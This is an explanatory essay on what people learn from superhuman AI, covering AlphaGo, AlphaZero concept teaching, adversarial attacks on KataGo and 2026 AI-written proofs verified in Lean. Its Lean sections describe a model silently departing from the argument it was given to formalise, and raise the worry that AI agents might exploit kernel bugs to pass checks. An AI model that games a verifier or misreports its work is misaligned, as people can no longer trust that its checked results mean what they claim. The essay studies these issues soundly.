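The main developer of KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human player, gave a fuller explanation in the online discussion. The sequences that follow move 37 are simple, and a professional can easily see the shapes they lead to. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. Professionals in 2016 had no feel for this. Some may have it now from practising with programs, but mostly they could not put it into words.

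A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. This is not directly comparable with the 1 in 10,000 figure, which estimated how likely a human was to play the move. Still, a move that was almost unthinkable for people is an ordinary candidate for a strong program. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played the same move after making one exchange.

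The move probably mattered less to the game than its fame suggests. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page calls it pivotal, but KataGo's developer says that modern programs rate the position about the same before and after it, and that both players had other moves that were about as good. Anyone can check this by running KataGo on the game.

Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance by Google's estimate, and Lee won that game. Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond, after reviewing it, was convinced the move did not work. It had still led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake, which DeepMind's team was trying to understand. A low probability therefore measures how much a move surprises people, and is a poor guide to how good or deep the move is.

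AlphaGo's move 37 baffled players more because the judgement behind it was opaque than because the idea was deep. Players later acquired some of that judgement through practice, so they can now reuse the idea more easily than they can explain it.

### Finding new concepts inside AlphaZero

Go players had to infer AlphaGo's ideas from its games. For chess, researchers have tried to take ideas directly from a program's internal computations. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network had still developed many of the concepts human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; final version in the journal *PNAS*, 2025), looked for concepts that human players did not have,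 then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, given by a set of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

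The researchers found such directions using AlphaZero's search, which compares many possible sequences of moves. They took the sequence AlphaZero chose and a worse one from the same position, then looked for weights that gave the chosen sequence the higher score at every step. Many sets of weights can do this, so they picked the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. This makes most of the weights zero and leaves out irrelevant information.

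Suppose a network had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen sequence and (2, 1, 1) in the worse one. Only the second value differs, so it gets all the weight, and the candidate concept is whatever makes that value rise. The real calculation used up to 16,384 activations and several worse sequences, some of which branched off later. When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the comparison.

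The researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, because AlphaZero probably learned the ideas behind such moves late in training. They also focused on two layers of its network where the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those from grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, there were 8,269 such directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games.

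This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They collected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

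The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from a given number of basic directions found in human games, and then from the same number found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the error of the first reconstruction minus the error of the second. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 passed both.

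A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. It does not prove that no person ever had the idea, since players may know a plan and rarely use it. The teachability filter also limits what the study can show about how difficult AlphaZero's concepts can be, because the researchers would have discarded any concept that was too hard for the student program, and no grandmaster would have seen it.

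### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

The four grandmasters in the study all held or had held world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts and went through three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players chose moves without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the sequences AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, and never described the concepts in words.

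All four improved. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

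One puzzle illustrates a concept that the grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black to push a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange. White is better after this sacrifice because Black's pawn has moved, and would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

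A player who knows this can explain why the detour matters and predict what would happen without it, so the idea in this position is comprehensible. The concept as a whole is harder to define. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. Still, the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

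The study has no human control group, which makes the gains difficult to interpret. The players may have learned the specific concepts or just to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think it less likely with players who constantly search for unusual ideas. Each player solved only a dozen puzzles, so differences in difficulty could also have affected the scores, and the largest gain came from a player who started at zero and could not have done worse. A control group of grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions, as the student program did. Without that comparison, the result is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues describe it. It is good evidence that champions can learn something from examples chosen this way, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

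Newer work suggests that human concepts can be harder to detect in a network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or the same ideas in a form that the detection methods miss. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face a similar ambiguity.

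### Human Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go is on a much larger scale, because a whole profession began training with superhuman programs at about the same time. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They found that decisions became significantly better after such programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before in the same situation also became more common, and were now associated with better play.

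A comparison between players with and without access to the programs makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of the research, describes a study in which Go players in the Korean Army, who could not use the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also covers work by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality had been fairly stable until a free program of the new kind appeared in early 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

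Players could have made better moves by memorising the machine's choices, without understanding the game better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such a program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy its solutions and pass them on. A copied move would also count as novel the first time a person played it. Shin and colleagues checked for memorisation, and Scientific American reports that memorisation could not fully explain the improvement and was unlikely to explain the novelty.

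Professionals also described a change in attitude. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, told Google DeepMind (2017) that players felt freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". An amateur in the discussion of move 37 said that some opening sequences had disappeared from amateur games "because we have been told they are now bad", although average players lacked the skill to understand why. Amateurs can therefore end up following, without understanding it, the same machine advice that improves a professional's judgement.

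KataGo's developer thinks players benefited mainly from fast and consistent feedback on their mistakes, and less from any big new strategy. They still did not catch up with the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human rating at no more than 3,900 on the Elo scale, and AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185. By the standard formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

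### The flaw in KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) showed that the best programs, despite their large lead over human players, lacked some knowledge of Go that a good amateur has. Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into a blunder that a human player would easily avoid.

The adversary sets up the blunder by letting KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed loop. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses enough stones to lose the game. The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move.

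One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help. People had needed a machine to find the flaw, but they could exploit it once they had seen it.

The flaw was hard to fix. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained adversary used another ring attack to win 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added positions from that attack too. A further adversary, which used a larger and more oblong ring, won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching 16 times as many positions per move. The lower success rate suggests that the extra training had made attacks harder to find, but KataGo had still not learned the general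 rule, which people easily apply to a ring of any shape.

KataGo's record before the attack did not reveal the problem, because sensible opponents had no reason to build such positions. If its developers had been able to read how it judged whether a group was safe, they might have noticed that the method failed for rings. They had only its moves and evaluations, so someone had to discover the failure by attacking it. People can miss weaknesses in a strong system when they cannot follow how it works, and a long series of wins is poor evidence about situations that never came up.

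### Why games are a favourable case

In chess and Go, the rules do not change and everyone agrees who has won. If a program recommends a strange move, researchers can test it by playing out the same position a thousand times with the move and a thousand times without it. A hospital cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, and a government cannot rerun a year with a different budget.

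Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because players have built up knowledge of the game over a long time, which gives a good estimate of what people already know, and because ratings make skill easy to measure. The players they taught had also spent most of their lives studying chess, and few other fields have such complete records or such well-prepared learners.

The researchers used AlphaZero's own moves as the correct answers. This is reasonable in chess, because anyone who doubts an answer can play the position out and see who wins. Where no such test exists, a student who had only learned to agree with the machine would get the same mark as one who had learned something true.

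## OpenAI's proofs of autumn 2026: machine checking and slow peer review

A computer can settle whether a mathematical proof is correct by checking that each step follows from earlier ones, however strange the proof looks to a person. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians relied on such checks to accept several famous results that none of them could yet explain.

### A proof that taught its readers little

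The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid in smooth motion could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, counteracts this by smoothing out the motion.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had proved that singularities can form. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous near the vortex and must cancel precisely for the force to stay smooth.

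Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they had learned to build singularities from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. The Millennium problem requires the total force to be smooth too, but theirs stopped being smooth when they combined the layers. OpenAI's agents overcame this obstacle. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several related problems, also with the help of AI.

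Specialists therefore knew the problem, the strategy and the missing step, but still found OpenAI's 166-page paper nearly unreadable. Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "doesn't teach us much". It does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the idea connects with other work. Buckmaster called the paper "terribly written". According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had warned on 3 September that a company could solve the problem with a huge private search and add almost nothing to mathematics.

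These complaints mainly reflect an opacity gap, because the mathematicians had the whole argument in front of them and could not see why the agents had built it that way. They are not evidence that the ideas are too deep for people, and 166 pages is not too much for a specialist to read. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". A good introduction might close much of the gap. Buckmaster admits that his own paper with Alpöge was also rushed and heavily influenced by AI, but says that its introduction at least has all the key ideas.

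Even so, few mathematicians doubt the theorem. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, and Gómez-Serrano says it compiled as expected, meaning Lean accepted the code.

### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer programs were correct. To formalise a theorem, someone first writes its statement in Lean. The proof is then code that constructs what the statement requires.

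One example is the statement that every multiple of 4 is even. A multiple of 4 has the form 4*k* and an even number has the form 2*m*, where *k* and *m* are whole numbers. The proof must therefore give a suitable *m* for every *k*. It gives *m* = 2*k*, and Lean checks that 4*k* = 2 × 2*k*. A long proof contains an enormous number of such steps, each using either a basic rule of logic or a result that Lean has already checked.

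A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each proof. It does not matter whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject any faulty step.

Large formalisations used to need teams of volunteers, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra formalised and checked the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that the cost of formal checking has fallen by a factor of about 10,000. At that rate, a check that once cost a year of a specialist's salary would now cost the equivalent of 12 minutes' pay.

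The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a tiny proof of a theorem that took the mathematician Andrew Wiles more than seven years to prove. The theorem is true, but Lean accepted the tiny proof only because of a bug. The bug was in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

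Independent kernels protect against such errors. Lean (2026) lists several written from scratch, in Rust and in Lean itself, alongside the original in C++. A proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will probably fail in another, which would reveal the bug. This protection matters more for machine-written proofs than for human ones. A reader of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that bugs seem to show up only in examples built to trigger them. Another replies that a swarm of unchecked AI agents might well find a bug and use it. That worry is reasonable, since people write proofs to convince other people, whereas agents may aim only to pass the check.

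### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has promoted Lean for years. On 12 November 2026 he set out four questions that people should ask about any proof an AI system writes in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the statement mathematicians have in mind?
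2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can deal with the last three. A Lean file can compile without a complete proof, because the keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved and triggers only a warning. An author can also change a definition. If a file defined "smooth" so that every function counted as smooth, Lean would accept meaningless proofs of smoothness. A program called comparator looks for such changes by comparing the theorem in the file with a trusted version of its statement. According to Torres, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the tests for his third and fourth questions on many of the results OpenAI released in October.

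A person has to judge whether the formal statement means what was intended, since only people know what they meant to ask. This usually takes much less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company announced in early September, has 13 million lines of Lean. The statement it proves is only that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and a schoolchild can check that this is the right equation. The Navier–Stokes statement is harder to read, because it depends on definitions of smooth force and finite energy, but it is still far shorter than the proof.

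### The written proof and the Lean proof

Buzzard's questions concern only the Lean code and its statement. The code may come with a paper for people to read, whose argument may differ from the code's. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the argument in OpenAI's paper differs from the one in its Lean code.

The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code results from how AI systems translate proofs. The system writes a version in Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. It succeeds as soon as the code proves the theorem, whether or not the code follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from that argument.

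Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1, whereas the expression is 1. The model's code instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where neither factor is negative in the required range. Lean accepted the code, so a reader could have wrongly concluded that the written proof was correct.

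One of the mismatches between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code concerns Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result about an equation on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). The lemma limits how sharply the equation's solution can vary, given how sharply a known function *F* varies. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean code uses *m* + 5.

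The paper's number comes from a short calculation. Mathematicians can write *F* as a sum of waves with different frequencies. If *F* has *m* + 4 well-behaved derivatives, a wave of frequency *r* has size at most about 1/*r*^(*m*+4). Solving the equation can multiply this by *r*, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by *r*^*m*, which leaves 1/*r*³. There are roughly *r* waves with a frequency near *r*, so together they contribute about 1/*r*². The sum of these contributions over all frequencies is finite, so the solution's *m*th derivatives stay bounded. With one derivative fewer, the contributions would be about 1/*r*, and their sum would be infinite. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative than it needs, so its contributions shrink like 1/*r*³.

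The Lean estimate is weaker than the one in the paper because it assumes more about *F*. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem with it, but a mathematician who used the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere would be relying on something that Lean had not checked. In this case, a specialist can check it by hand in a few lines.

Another, more substantial mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical, where both versions estimate an effect of the pressure. The paper's estimate depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean estimate also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two estimates hard to compare. To support its estimate, the paper cites a published theorem about the operators that connect pressure with velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about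 the same operators, but needs an extra derivative.

The researchers compared the texts by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They also asked GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had used for the formalisation, about each of the two passages. Each time, it took a little over three minutes to describe how the formalisation departed from the paper.

Lean has verified a proof that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to a singularity, but this does not show whether the 166-page paper that people read is correct. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim to have found an error in the paper. They argue that it needs the same peer review as any other, and that the Lean code cannot replace that review. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he believes the code contains a genuine solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its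 models may have found two distinct proofs.

If OpenAI is right, the mismatch does not undermine the theorem and could be useful, because mathematicians often learn from comparing two proofs. But readers would have to understand each proof separately. Someone stuck on a step in the paper might not find that step in the Lean code.

### Why faithful translation is hard

Bastounis and colleagues also proved a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, then defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *n* exists. If the equation has a whole-number solution for every whole number, *n* does not exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

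No program can decide for every such equation whether *n* exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running, and no ordinary program can solve it. The researchers then construct ever harder versions of the question, without limit, and conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem in the classification they use.

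Lean does not catch this kind of mistake. For example, the equation *x* + *y* = *n*, where *x* and *y* can be zero, has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 for every *n*, so the textbook's number does not exist. But Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers as 0. A translation that uses this convention sets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the remark about *r*.

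The theorem rules out only an automatic translator that must reach a correct verdict on every possible text. A translator that may answer "I don't know" can avoid the problem, and few papers define their objects awkwardly enough to cause it. People have no known method for settling all these cases either. Finding out how often real translations go wrong requires experiments.

In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 checked declarations in about 500,000 lines of code, but members of the Lean community found serious problems with the work. Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had a formal version. Jack McCarthy examined that book and concluded that the accurate figure was zero. Brian Nugent found that the part of another book that the system had proved was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared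 library of mathematics. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

The experts noticed quickly in this case, but mistakes will be harder to notice as formal proofs grow. A mistake can also spread if a mistranslated statement enters Mathlib, because other authors may build on it, believing it means what its name suggests. Lean would still check their reasoning correctly, but their results would not mean what the authors thought.

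### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Reported totals differ because they measure different things. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) explains that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may include several proofs or consequences of one discovery. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, leaving 719. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine's November coverage, gives 377 results, which may include later additions.

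The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9 per cent led to a family of results. OpenAI did not publish data on the problems the model failed to solve. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, a service the public can buy. One of the manuscripts made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, weeks before another AI-assisted proof settled it.

The withdrawal suggests that machine checking is useful. OpenAI removed the three manuscripts because of a sign error, and thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that they had no Lean proofs. The company also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and some to clarify their conditions. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, came with Lean code. Techno-Science puts the share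 at about 42 per cent of the main results. Readers still have to check the rest, and many of the papers run to over 100 pages.

Readers also have little information about how the model found its results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families, and that these are abridged. For the other 362, mathematicians have the finished argument but no record of the failed attempts or of why the model chose its approach, which they could ask a human author about.

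OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, about the release. The group wanted OpenAI to publish promptly and give details of the model, the prompts and the computing power. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not give the computing time for each problem. These details would help outsiders judge how hard a result was for the machine, which may differ greatly from how hard it is for people.

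### A proof in the hands of five physicists

Later in October, OpenAI released a result on Yang–Mills theory in a different way. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, without approximations, and that it predicts no massless particles. The second part is called the mass gap.

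OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved existence. The company's statement, which the mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the written proof to 9 September and the completed formalisation to 16 October. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, who kept it private because they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. OpenAI's mathematical advisory group called for immediate release.

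The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied, and published about a million lines of Lean. It had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, which is the first of Buzzard's questions. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the members' comment on the long text, which "we do not claim to fully understand". The committee's five distinguished physicists had therefore verified a result without fully understanding it.

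Checking the statement was more contentious than checking the proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit argues that the official problem description excludes this kind of existence proof, which shows that some sequence of approximations approaches a limit but establishes too little about the limit. Before the code came out, a reader of one of Woit's posts had raised the related difficulty that a complicated construction might lead to a theory without forces, which someone would have to rule out. Lean cannot settle whether the theorem proved in the code is the one the prize problem requires.

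Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee released the 1,147 pages later in November, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". The month of secrecy had achieved little by then, because other groups had used AI agents to produce their own explanatory documents within hours of the code's release. Bastounis and colleagues would point out that someone still has to check whether such a document describes the code faithfully.

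People may eventually be able to understand this proof. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated. He believes that with "ten Balabans" the programme would have been finished by the 1990s. His view suggests a shortage of labour more than a depth gap.

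### What refereeing is for

Journals normally decide whether to publish a result by sending it to referees, specialists who usually work without pay. This is slow in every field. Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon, who study academic publishing, found in 2013 that papers took an average of about nine months from submission to publication in chemistry, a little over a year in mathematics, and 18 months in business and economics. Those figures include revision and the wait for publication as well as refereeing. In the American Mathematical Society's surveys, mathematics journals typically take between six months and a year to accept a paper, and some leading ones take longer.

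Unusual proofs can take far longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, reliant on large computer calculations, of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, which was completed in 2014.

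The October release would overwhelm this system. If each of the 719 manuscripts needed two referees for 40 hours each, the reviews would take 57,520 hours, or about 29 working years, from the few specialists who know each subject well enough. Forty hours is probably too low for papers of over 100 pages.

If the purpose of refereeing is to catch errors, machines can remove most of this bottleneck. Tao told Live Science in early 2026 (*"Proof by intimidation"*) that AI-written arguments always look convincing, right or wrong, and that requiring them to be written in a formal language would in principle solve most of the problem. Human experts miss errors too. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 to applause and newspaper headlines, but a reviewer later found a serious flaw in it. A complete formalisation would have exposed the flaw before anyone celebrated, although nobody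 in 1993 could have produced one in a reasonable time.

Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar at the University of Bath, thinks this misunderstands the purpose of peer review. In *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* (2026), he calls it one of the few remaining places where the scientific community talks to itself. A referee who is late because they are unsure may be doing what the field needs. He also asks who would be answerable if a machine's report decided whether a paper was accepted, since an author can question and persuade a human referee.

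Bhardwaj is writing about language models that produce referees' reports. His objection that these models imitate understanding does not apply to Lean, because a kernel can reject a faulty step without understanding it. His point about conversation does apply to mathematics, as the flaw in Wiles's proof illustrates. The referee's objection led Wiles to spend another year on the argument, with help from Richard Taylor, and their repair produced a method that number theorists have used ever since. An AI system that silently repaired the flaw while translating the proof into Lean would have produced a correct proof sooner, but perhaps without anyone noticing that there was something to learn.

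After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a broader version of this argument in a statement published on 11 September, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". In the passage Bastounis and colleagues quote, the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. By early October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 colleagues had signed the statement.

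A solved problem can lose some of its value as a way of training people and generating ideas, whether or not anyone understands the solution. But the medallists' argument does not make fast checking undesirable, because a verdict also helps mathematicians decide where to spend their time. Even Woit, who calls the Yang–Mills text "slop", grants in a reply to a reader that a Lean proof of something new and important shows that the paper contains something worthwhile, so it may be worth digging through. Without the check, a referee could spend months on a paper before finding that it was wrong.

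The greater risk is that researchers will neglect to explain a proof once its code compiles. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* observes that authors now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean check was unfinished, but he still felt he had to publish early. Quanta Magazine reports that he apologised for one of the papers he released, calling it "AI slop". If authors get the credit when the code compiles, they have less reason to spend the following year explaining the proof.

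OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand its major results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), its advisory group described publication as the start of a process and said that people need time to fit the work into existing mathematics. Journals could support this by asking for the Lean code first. Referees would then check that the written argument holds up and explains why each main step is there, rather than certify that the theorem is true. Someone has to check the 166 pages on Navier–Stokes this way in any case, because the Lean check covered a different proof.

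## The Riemann hypothesis proof: from unreadable code to a human explanation

Unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, which came with a paper, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November 2026 as computer code alone. Mathematicians became confident that the hypothesis was true before anyone, including the proof's author, could fully explain why. Over the next two weeks, people and AI systems cut the code to less than a hundredth of its length and wrote more than 3,000 pages of explanation.

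### What Riemann conjectured

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get bigger, but the gaps between them are irregular. Since 1896 mathematicians have had a proven formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and a refined version of the formula gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. Mathematicians did not know how large such errors could become.

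In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected these errors with the zeta function, which takes in one number and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero, are points on a plane. Those at −2, −4, −6 and so on do not matter here. Each of the others adds a ripple to the count of primes below *n*. If the zero's horizontal position is *a*, the ripple grows roughly like *n*^*a*, so zeros further to the right add larger ripples. These zeros are symmetric around the vertical line at ½, so any zero to the left of the line has a partner to the right. The errors are therefore smallest if all these zeros lie on the line, and Riemann conjectured that they do.

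For primes below a trillion, a zero on the line produces a ripple on the scale of one million, and a zero with real part 0.6 would produce one about 16 times as large. With every zero on the line, the estimate for primes below a million is off by at most about 550.

By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros are on the line, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. But there are infinitely many zeros, so such checks could never prove the hypothesis. Many published theorems assume it, and a proof makes them unconditional. The generalised hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions, which describe, for example, how evenly the primes are spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

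### Code without a paper

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on fluids, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved both the original and the generalised hypothesis. The work had taken about six weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates its start to 6 October and the decisive combination of methods to 15 November.

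Alpöge had chosen the approach and guided Claude towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem he already understood. He wrote, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he acknowledged that he had not mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports his warning in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

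The proof was 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file and ran three checkers besides Lean's own kernel. One accepted the proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. A person who read a line every five seconds would need about 12 working years to finish.

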